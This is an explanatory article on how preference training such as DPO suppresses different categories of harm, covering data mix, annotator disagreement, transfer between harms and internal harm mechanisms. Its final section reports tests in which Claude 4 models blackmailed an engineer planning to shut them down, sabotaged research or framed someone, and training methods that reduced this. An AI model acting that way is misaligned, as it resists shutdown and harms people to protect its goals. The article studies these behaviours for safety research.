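3. The team sorts the pairs from easy to hard, divides them into three equal groups and trains on one group at a time. Within each group, training begins with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a slowing rate. Half the group is available after a quarter of the steps.
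4. After each of the first two groups, the newly trained model becomes the reference model from which DPO measures further changes.

Training used the same number of steps as standard DPO, except for Yi, which had fewer. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, the harmful response rate fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. For the rare categories it fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, and for the others from 16.5% to 4.4%.

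Staged training reduced the rates in rare and common categories by almost the same proportion, 75% and 73%. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rare categories improved by more percentage points, 22.2 compared with 12.1, but those categories started higher. When prompts that were not clearly harmful are excluded, the common categories improve more, with their rate falling 84%, from 13.8% to 2.3%. With that exclusion, the rate in rare categories was about 2.1 times as high as in common ones after standard DPO, and about 3.3 times as high after staged training. The rank correlation with training share also became slightly stronger, at −0.39 with child sexual abuse included and −0.85 without it.

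These results count against quantity as the only cause, because models trained with the new method produced far fewer harmful answers than those trained with standard DPO on the same pairs. The clearest case is illegal activity, where the rate fell from 21.6% to 2.6%, so the high rate after standard DPO was not due to a lack of pairs. But rare categories were still at a disadvantage under the new method, so quantity, or something that goes with it, may still affect which harms remain.

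Staged training also changes how often the model sees each pair. Under the schedule in step 3, the easiest pairs appear about twice as often as they would in random sampling, those halfway through their group's order appear about as often, and the hardest almost never appear. If the pairs about fraud were easier than the others in their groups, the method would have raised fraud's effective share of training. Kumar and colleagues did not report difficulty by category, so using the same data does not necessarily mean that each harm had the same influence.

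The ordering within groups appears to matter more than the new reference models. Gradually adding harder pairs to a single pool, with no stages, lowered the harmful response rate by 9.7 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method. Staged training also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed close to zero.

The study also varied the total amount of data. When staged training used half the pairs instead of the full set, Qwen's average harmful response rate rose from 4% to 46%, while LLaMA's rose from 11% to 12%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but halving the data clearly raised Qwen's rate much more than LLaMA's.

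More pairs did not always help. Kumar and colleagues built a set of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, an earlier data set by the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF. After standard DPO on this larger set, LLaMA gave harmful responses 72% of the time on average and Qwen 59%, compared with 22% and 38% after training on the smaller, cleaned set. The larger set had only 4,617 different prompts, with about ten pairs for each. Its labels also seemed noisier, since the trained models ranked only 61% to 63% of its held-out pairs correctly, compared with 84% to 89% for the cleaned set.

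### What happens when researchers change the mix?

A direct test would change one harm category's share of the training data, keep the total amount of data and the training method fixed, and report the results for every category. The closest experiments each do only part of this.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) compared random samples of safety examples with samples that had equal numbers from each harm category. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus the safety examples. The scores below rate the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, the score was 2.37.

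| Safety examples | Random sample | Equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Balancing the categories helped a little, but the total number of examples mattered much more. At 150 examples, balancing helped about as much as adding 30 random examples. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. Pham and colleagues also report only an average over all harms, so balancing could have helped the rare categories considerably while making the common ones slightly worse, and the average would not show it.

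*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) used DPO on a model that controls a robot, and compared preference pairs sampled uniformly with pairs balanced across tasks. Uniform sampling made the robot safer on one task but less safe on two others. Balanced sampling made it safer on three tasks in all three training runs, with an average safety score of 90.8, compared with 87.5 for uniform sampling. But the balanced runs also had twice as many training steps and a different batch composition, so *SafeVLA-Bench* cautions against crediting the balance alone.

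A developer can also leave the data as they are and change the objective. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_k\; L_k(\pi)$$

Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm raises a group's weight during training as its losses accumulate, so a small group can have as much influence as a large one. It improved results for the worst-off groups on a set of opinion questions from around the world. They note that the groups could also be topics, but they did not test harm categories. They also acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that such weights might matter less with long enough training.

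The amount of data needed to suppress a harm may also depend on the training method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) varied the number of harmful prompts from 8 to 128 and found that this made little difference to its method, in which a model learns from its own answers. The experiment changed the total and the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether the same holds when the shares of individual harms change.

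In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) come closest to varying one kind of harm at a time, though they sorted prompts by form instead of topic. Explicit prompts contain something prohibited, such as a slur, but show no malicious intent. Implicit prompts show malicious intent without naming anything prohibited. They fixed the number of implicit examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000, raised the number of explicit examples from 0 to 100,000, and trained with DPO.

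At first, adding explicit examples improved safety on both kinds of prompt. Safety on implicit prompts then levelled off, and adding implicit examples beyond about 3,000 made little difference. Safety on explicit prompts kept improving as the data grew, but never passed 90%. The same number of additional examples can therefore improve safety a lot for one kind of harm and hardly at all for another.

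Tan and colleagues also found that a Llama model trained on a mixture of 14,000 safety examples answered 90% of a set of hard prompts safely, while the same model trained on 60,000 examples with standard DPO answered only 78% safely. The smaller run used a new training method as well as a chosen mix, so the difference can't all be attributed to the mix. On two other test sets, the model trained on 60,000 examples was slightly safer. It was also less capable, with its average score on general tests falling from 67% to 60%.

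They attribute the limit on explicit prompts to the model's inability to always identify what a prompt is about. For example, acetomorphine is another name for heroin, but the word looks much like acetaminophen, a common painkiller. A model that can't distinguish the two can learn to refuse requests for illegal drugs and still answer one about acetomorphine. When the team let a trained model retrieve outside information and review its own answers, its safety score on explicit prompts rose from 73% to 90% without further preference training.

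## What happens when annotators disagree, or their comparisons say little about safety?

Collecting more preference pairs about a harm helps only if the raters' choices agree. When some raters choose the safe answer and others the harmful one, the pairs partly cancel out. When both answers are equally safe, the choice between them teaches the model about something else, such as length or tone.

### What a divided vote does to the reward

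If a share $p$ of raters prefers the safe answer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of

$$r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{harmful}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model starts with a harmful response rate of 80% for each of two harms. For the first, 95% of raters prefer the safe answer, so the reward gap is ln 19, or 2.94. For the second, 60% prefer it, so the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41. With $\beta = 0.5$, preference training multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 361 for the first harm but only by 2.25 for the second. The harmful response rate falls to 1.1% for the first harm and 64% for the second.

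| Raters who prefer the safe answer | Reward gap | Final harmful rate, β = 0.5 | Final harmful rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.1% | below 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 64% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 90% | 99.6% |

When the lab penalises drift less heavily (last column), training suppresses even the contested harm, but it also amplifies the raters' mistakes. If only 40% of raters recognise the safe answer as better, the model gives the harmful one almost every time.

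The calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, that the reward model fits the average vote exactly, and that training reaches the ideal solution. Real reward models often fail to fit the average vote.

### What the average hides

When 60% of votes favor the safe answer, every rater may be unsure and choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always choose it while the other 40% never do. The average vote is the same in both cases, so the reward gap is too.

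Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The ranking therefore depends much more on how often people prefer an answer than on how much it matters to them.

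Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading an irrelevant paragraph about the grant, while 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of them prefer the answer without it, so training makes the model mention it less. A stereotype that most raters barely notice and a few find degrading could survive training for the same reason.

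Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They warn that giving more weight to strong feelings gives influence to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. A reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF isn't given information about whether raters judged a pair by helpfulness or by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

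### How often raters disagree

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, too few to show how opinion is distributed. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters came from a range of ages and ethnic groups, with nearly equal numbers of men and women. The researchers dropped 19 of them for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging it unsafe. They rated conversations safe just over 60% of the time, unsafe 33% of the time and otherwise unsure. A companion set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

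An in-house safety expert also labelled the 350 conversations, and five others checked the labels. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label in 34% of the conversations. Only the expert label was "unsafe" in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd's was in 4%. The experts aren't necessarily right, but a lab that replaced their labels with majority votes would lose many more "unsafe" labels than it gained.

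DICES has ratings of single conversations, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in preference pairs. They obtained the individual votes behind two existing data sets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each). Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement.

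Most of these disputes had little to do with harm. Length was a factor in 38% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Safety was a factor in 16% of the MultiPref pairs and none of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In another 20% of the MultiPref pairs, both responses were refusals and annotators disagreed about how the model should decline. Only about 5% of the disputes in either set were over whether to comply or refuse.

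### Reward models that ignore the split

Zhang and colleagues found that actual reward models often produce a large reward gap when annotators disagree, whereas the gap in the calculation is small. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Training on every individual vote did not make reward models better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

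When annotators disagree about a harm, training can suppress it or reward it more strongly than their votes imply, depending on which side the reward model favours. AI judges also favour one side. Zhang and colleagues gave one judge pairs of answers on which annotators had disagreed, drawn from Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, where one answer complied and the other refused. The judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

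### Which harms divide raters most?

Annotators tend to disagree most about harms of attitude and degree. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how models treat disabled people, annotators' overall agreement on whether an answer was harmful was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means treating disabled people as if they didn't exist, and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Yet the same annotators gave erasure prompts some of the highest harm ratings, so they agreed that the category was serious even though they disagreed about which answers belonged to it.

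Raters also disagree about hate speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of 15,383 posts in HateXplain, a data set that labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal. In a separate test portion, annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the disputed posts, which may not matter much to a lab that wants its model to produce neither. On the other 57.4%, at least one annotator must have considered the post normal, which is a more serious problem for training.

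Even expert annotators can disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where ratings deviated from their average by 0.60 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed least about answers on ADHD, where the deviation was 0.46 points.

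These figures probably overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree in preference pairs. A rater who scores every answer a point lower than a lenient one does can still prefer the same answer in each pair. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for acknowledging the limits of AI, because few reminded the user that the advice came from an AI and not a professional. If that psychiatrist compared the answers in pairs on this criterion, most pairs would tie.

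Preference training can also suppress a harm that raters disagree about. Suicide and self-harm had one of the highest refusal rates in the comparison of 14 harm categories described earlier. People can agree that a model must not explain suicide methods and still disagree about how it should comfort someone in distress. Nobody has measured suppression and rater agreement for the same set of harm categories, so it is unknown how much disagreement affects suppression in finished models.

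Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, come closest to a broad survey of opinion. They had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high severity, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. Ratings tended to be higher for prompts that involved crime or harm to children, and lower for those that involved psychological or social harm. If raters apply the same priorities when comparing responses, psychological harms will get smaller reward gaps even when raters agree on which response is better.

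### Comparisons with no safety signal

Raters can agree completely on which answer is better and still say nothing about safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two medical answers and also scored each one from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. They report that the chosen answer was "no safer" in 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons. That figure includes both ties and the 4.0% of cases in which the chosen answer was less safe. Separating them gives:

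| Criterion | Chosen answer better | Tied | Chosen answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When clinicians scored one answer as safer than the other, they preferred the safer answer 93% of the time. But the same person made both judgements, and liking an answer may have raised its safety score, so independent raters could find more conflicts between preference and safety.

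The 42% of ties differ from the mislabelled pairs in the previous section because the label can accurately record which answer the clinician preferred. A tie may mean that both answers were safe or that both were dangerous, and the published rates don't distinguish these cases. Either way, the reward model learns from other differences between the answers. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did, though the two groups of features overlapped heavily. Whether an answer refused or referred the user elsewhere made almost no difference to their choices.

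Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing the preference label when the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They did this to rank models, but a lab could apply the same rule to training data. Reversing labels this way would change at most about 6% of these pairs and leave the ties unchanged.

### Remedies and their costs

A lab can ask annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately, so that a fluent answer can win on one and lose on the other. Ji and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement for PKU-SafeRLHF, along with single judgements that combined them. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The harm model also learned whether each answer was harmful in itself, so even a pair of equally dangerous answers is useful for training, because both are labelled "harmful" whichever one wins.

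Judges then compared three chat models with their earlier versions. The models trained on separate judgements won on harmlessness 87%, 94% and 93% of the time, compared with 86%, 89% and 87% for those trained on combined judgements. They also won more often on helpfulness. The two approaches used different training algorithms, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Separate judgements also require raters to answer more questions about each pair.

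Severity labels record how serious a harm is, which a simple preference between responses does not. Ji and colleagues define minor harm as short-lived and recoverable without outside help, moderate harm as needing professional or government intervention, and severe harm as widespread and long-lasting. Their classifier found 85% of the moderate cases but only 47% of the minor ones, so automatic labelling could miss many of the mild harms that training already tends to neglect. The definitions also involve value judgements, since severe harm to one person, which would seem to include a suicide, counts as "moderate".

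Another approach is to model the spread of votes. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is larger when annotators are likely to disagree. It predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as a standard model. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each model ranked a pair that annotators disagreed on as more contentious than one they agreed on, where guessing would score 50%. The new model scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while the standard models they trained scored between 44% and 49%. The new model is accurate enough to flag pairs for review but not to identify every dispute, and training it requires several votes per pair.

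Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar model to make the reward more cautious. They scored each answer by a pessimistic estimate, the first percentile of its predicted scores, which for a normal distribution is

$$\mu - 2.33\,\sigma$$

A harmful but helpful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 then scores about −1.5. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.3, so it ranks higher. On the jailbreak prompts, the best version scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, down from 68.2%. Because the penalty applies to anything contested, it might also teach a model to avoid legitimate questions about politics or religion. These tests did not measure that effect.

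Keeping every rating may also help. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in Germany and the United States. They fine-tuned seven models with DPO, handling disagreement in five ways. Toxicity, as scored by an AI judge, fell by 0.242 when they kept all ratings, 0.229 when they averaged them, 0.158 with majority votes, 0.146 with one rating per answer and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings.

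This is partly because the unanimous set was small. Raters gave differing scores to about 85% of the answers, which left only around 260. But the amount of data probably doesn't explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting, since both methods reduce the votes on each answer to a single label. A more likely reason is that averaging slightly worsens an answer's score when a minority objects, while majority voting discards the objection.

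Labs can also train on the votes of particular groups. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the same scale. That is less than half the difference between keeping all votes and taking the majority. Agreement within each group was only between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a study of generated images with 637 raters from 30 demographic groups, found that raters in some narrower groups, such as young Black raters, agreed with one another noticeably more than raters in broad groups did. But labs need enough raters for each group they add.

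Predicting individual judgements avoids treating a group as if it had one opinion. In PluriHarms, raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points out of 100 when given the person's own earlier ratings, and by 25.6 points when given only the average ratings. A lab could use such predictions to adapt a model's tone or its treatment of dark humour to each user, but it could not reasonably let users opt out of safeguards on weapons instructions because they see no harm in them. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) instead trains a model so that its answers vary as human values do, and notes that few others have tried this.

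### Noise to remove or a difference to keep?

One argument for removing disagreement is that some of it is error. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 15% of their raters, and Zhang and colleagues found that easily missed mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% to 24% of divided pairs. Another argument is that a model has to respond in some way when a user asks a question. If a lab has decided that its model should not give a certain kind of answer, a rater who disagrees is not applying the policy, and treating that rater's vote as a legitimate alternative weakens a deliberate safeguard.

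Jafari and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that averaging the positions of the three psychiatrists they interviewed produces a compromise that none of them would endorse. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another worried that a cold but safe reply would make someone close the chat, and the third stressed cultural context. However, a lab could settle one of their largest disputes, whether a model must remind users that it is an AI, by writing the answer into the rubric. The labels would then be consistent, even though the psychiatrists would still disagree about what good care is.

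Discarding disputed cases is a risky way to get clean data. In *DisaBench*, two annotators agreed on 382 answers, of which 17.5% were harmful. They disagreed on another 143, and an additional rater judged 57 of those harmful. Keeping only the agreed cases would have removed nearly half of the harmful answers, and probably most of the subtle ones.

Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again some weeks later would help separate disagreement caused by carelessness from disagreement over values. Careless annotators will often change their answers, while those with a real difference in values should mostly repeat them. The lab could then drop the careless votes and openly decide on a policy for the rest.

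## Does safety learned on some harms and situations carry over to others?

A lab can collect preference pairs for only some of the harms and situations its model will encounter. Training might teach the model a general aversion to harm, in which case pairs about fraud would also make it less likely to help with blackmail. Or it might teach separate responses to familiar kinds of request, in which case the model's behavior on harms missing from the data would change little from pretraining. Experiments so far partly support both possibilities, since safety does carry over but the effect usually weakens as the test becomes less like the training data.

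### Training on a single harm

Some researchers call broad improvement after narrow safety training *emergent alignment*. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* looked for it by starting with Mistral-7B, a small open model, fine-tuned only to be helpful. The team trained copies on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary helpful answers and half safety examples. The safety examples covered many harms for some copies and only one, either harassment or illegal activity, for others.

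The safety answers came from a version of Constitutional AI in which a larger model did the rewriting. The team used four constitutions, based on the outcomes of actions (consequentialist), moral duties (deontological), virtues such as honesty and justice, and the model's deference to human authority ("subordinate").

Averaging the published harmful response rates over the four constitutions gives this table. The 240 test prompts came from HarmBench.

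| Test category | Before safety training | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal activity only | Trained on many harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 86% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Illegal activity | 93% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 27% | 20% | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 32% | 15% | 12% |
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 39% | 9% | 10% |
| All prompts | 92% | 25% | 13% | 9% |

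The fairest tests are the two for which the team checked the training data for overlap with the harm being tested. Two AI judges screened 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the team removed the two prompts they found. After training on harassment alone, the rate for chemical and biological prompts fell from 97.6% to between 31.9% and 44.3%, depending on the constitution. The judges found no misinformation among the illegal-activity prompts, and training on those cut the misinformation rate from 90.7% to between 13.3% and 28.9%.

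These are large drops for harms that the copies had never seen in safety training. But the average rate for chemical and biological prompts was still about four times as high after harassment training as after broad training. The 9% after illegal-activity training is weaker evidence of transfer, because nobody screened that data for chemical content and the categories overlap. For example, one of the project's chemical and biological prompts is a question about where to buy party drugs.

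The choice of constitution also affected how well safety carried over to misinformation. After broad training, the consequentialist and virtue-based copies were about equally safe on misinformation, at 5.2% and 4.1%. After training on illegal activity alone, their rates were 24.4% and 13.3%. A lab that compared the two constitutions only on harms it had trained for would have missed this difference.

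The researchers explain the transfer through personas. They think pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and fine-tuning selects one, so a few examples can make the model adopt that character's whole outlook. To test this, they asked the copies whether they would endorse various ethical statements, and found that training had changed more than when the copies declined. The deontological copy trained only on harassment gave the answer expected of a deontologist 96% of the time, up from 63% before training. The consequentialist copy gave the utilitarian answer 84% of the time, up from 61%.

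Two things limit the case for a general aversion to harm. First, HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the test can't separate better judgement from a greater readiness to refuse. Second, copyright stayed a weak spot even after training on many other harms, which is why the team left it out of the test. Besides the likely shortage of good copyright examples, the team suspects that some of the constitutions may handle the subject poorly.

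### Local and global harms

That experiment used supervised fine-tuning on model answers, but an older one found transfer with preference pairs. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers to write harmful prompts and label each as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a question about suicide methods, but recognising a local harm requires cultural knowledge. For example, one speaker wrote a prompt in Filipino asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group with poor access to schooling, shouldn't be educated.

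The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six languages, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. Safety examples made up 15% of the data. These were the harmful response rates, with the starting rates worked out from the published reductions:

| Safety examples | Local harms | Global harms |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
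| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on examples of either local or global harms reduced both kinds. Surprisingly, local examples reduced global harms more than global examples did, and the team could not explain why. The differences between training sets are less certain than the overall drop in harmful answers, because GPT-4 judged the answers and was lenient. On a sample of the DPO model's answers, GPT-4 rated 14.4% harmful, while human annotators rated 30.5% harmful.

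Safety carried over to most languages and harms, but the averages hid an exception. When Aakanksha and colleagues trained on both kinds of harm, harmful answers in French fell by about a third overall, but harmful answers to local prompts in French increased.

### What different harms have in common inside a model

One reason safety might carry over is that a model uses some of the same machinery to produce different harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for that machinery among the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each weight $w$ a score:

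$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

$L$ is the loss on a harmful answer, which is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(w)$, so a strongly negative score identifies a weight that helps produce the answer. The researchers averaged the scores over many answers, spared any weights important for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining high-ranking weights to zero.

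Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, at most about 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers even under strong jailbreaks. Removing weights found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The experiment excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, but weights for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

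Safety training seems to help separate a model's harmful abilities from its ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues found that the two were easier to separate in safety-trained models than in base models. Across checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, the separation developed gradually and grew especially after preference optimization. Different harmful abilities share weights, so a change made to suppress one could affect others. Orgad and colleagues did not test this by training a model against a single harm, so shared weights remain a plausible but undemonstrated cause of transfer.

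A shared mechanism can spread caution too widely as well. After the weights were gone, the models refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

Models also represent harms individually. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied the activations of three chat models, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a prompt. They wrote matched pairs of prompts in 11 harm categories. One pair asks for a plan to grow either cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones gives a direction $v_c$ for each category, and doing the same for all categories together gives a general harm direction $v_g$. The team then removed the general part:

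$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one. What remains, $\tilde{v}_c$, is specific to the category. If models responded only to harm in general, adding this remainder to the activations for a harmless prompt should not make the prompt seem harmful or cause a refusal.

For some categories it did both. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects on whether the models judged a harmless instruction harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five had little effect. This ranking was nearly the same in all three models, but the ranking for refusals varied more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate remainder raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The illegal activity remainder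 raised harm judgements by just 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time. A strong signal that something is harmful therefore doesn't always make a model likely to refuse it.

The five categories with weak remainders were malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the five named categories with the highest harmful response rates after standard DPO were nearly the same, with unqualified professional advice in place of tailored financial advice. Models may have only the general harm signal to rely on for these categories, or scarce training data and unclear boundaries may cause both results. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the match is only suggestive. Park and colleagues also found that adding a category's remainder in one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal in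 later layers.

### From topics to situations

A model may recognise a harm in a chat and still commit it when it has a goal and access to email and other tools. Anthropic found this problem in Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose blackmail in tests of "agentic misalignment". In these tests, researchers give a model a goal and put it in a fictional dilemma where unethical action would help, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

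Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: Anthropic's behavioural training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model reverted to its pretraining prior in these situations. They now think the gap was largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety data came from ordinary chats without tools.

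Preference training rewards only responses to the training prompts. On other prompts, the model keeps the habits it had before this training unless something it learned carries over. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence of a stronger effect, "alignment elasticity", in which models resist further training and return to tendencies from pretraining.

In this case, Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. Several results fit that account:

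- In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training belonged partly to the Claude character.
- Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned actions, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other test situations and the later chat training stayed the same.
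- Misalignment fell during reinforcement learning even in a model without the new data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this training was the cause.

### Why examples close to the test helped so little

The team tried training on more situations like the test. They generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. The table shows how this training affected Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

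| Added training data | Approximate size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, bait refused | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, bait refused with ethical reasoning | 30M tokens | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85M tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3M tokens | 1% |

Every transcript in the first set showed the right action, yet the rate fell by only 7 points. The team also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training, which worked even worse. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. A gap in preference data can therefore also weaken the preference model a lab would use to fix that gap.

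To get better answers, the team added instructions encouraging the AI that generated them to think about ethics, honesty and human oversight, then removed the instructions before training. With these instructions, the AI more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas in earlier transcripts it had often just carried on with the task. Training on the new transcripts brought the rate down to about 3%.

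The advice data looked much less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks what to do, and the assistant, which has no tools and faces no temptation itself, gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution. Yet training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the team skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

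Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the test score but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which covers situations outside the training data. The advice data produced the best overall result on an older version of that assessment.

A likely reason is that a model could learn more than one lesson from the test-like examples. It could learn not to harm people to reach its goals, or it could learn to recognise a scene with a threatened AI and a convenient secret, and to behave well in that scene. Either lesson would produce the right answer on every training example and lower the score on a test built the same way. Finding out which one the model learned requires testing it in a different kind of situation. Recognising the scene would not help with the advice data, because there the assistant has to explain what makes an action right or wrong.

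The production models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas resembling the test and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

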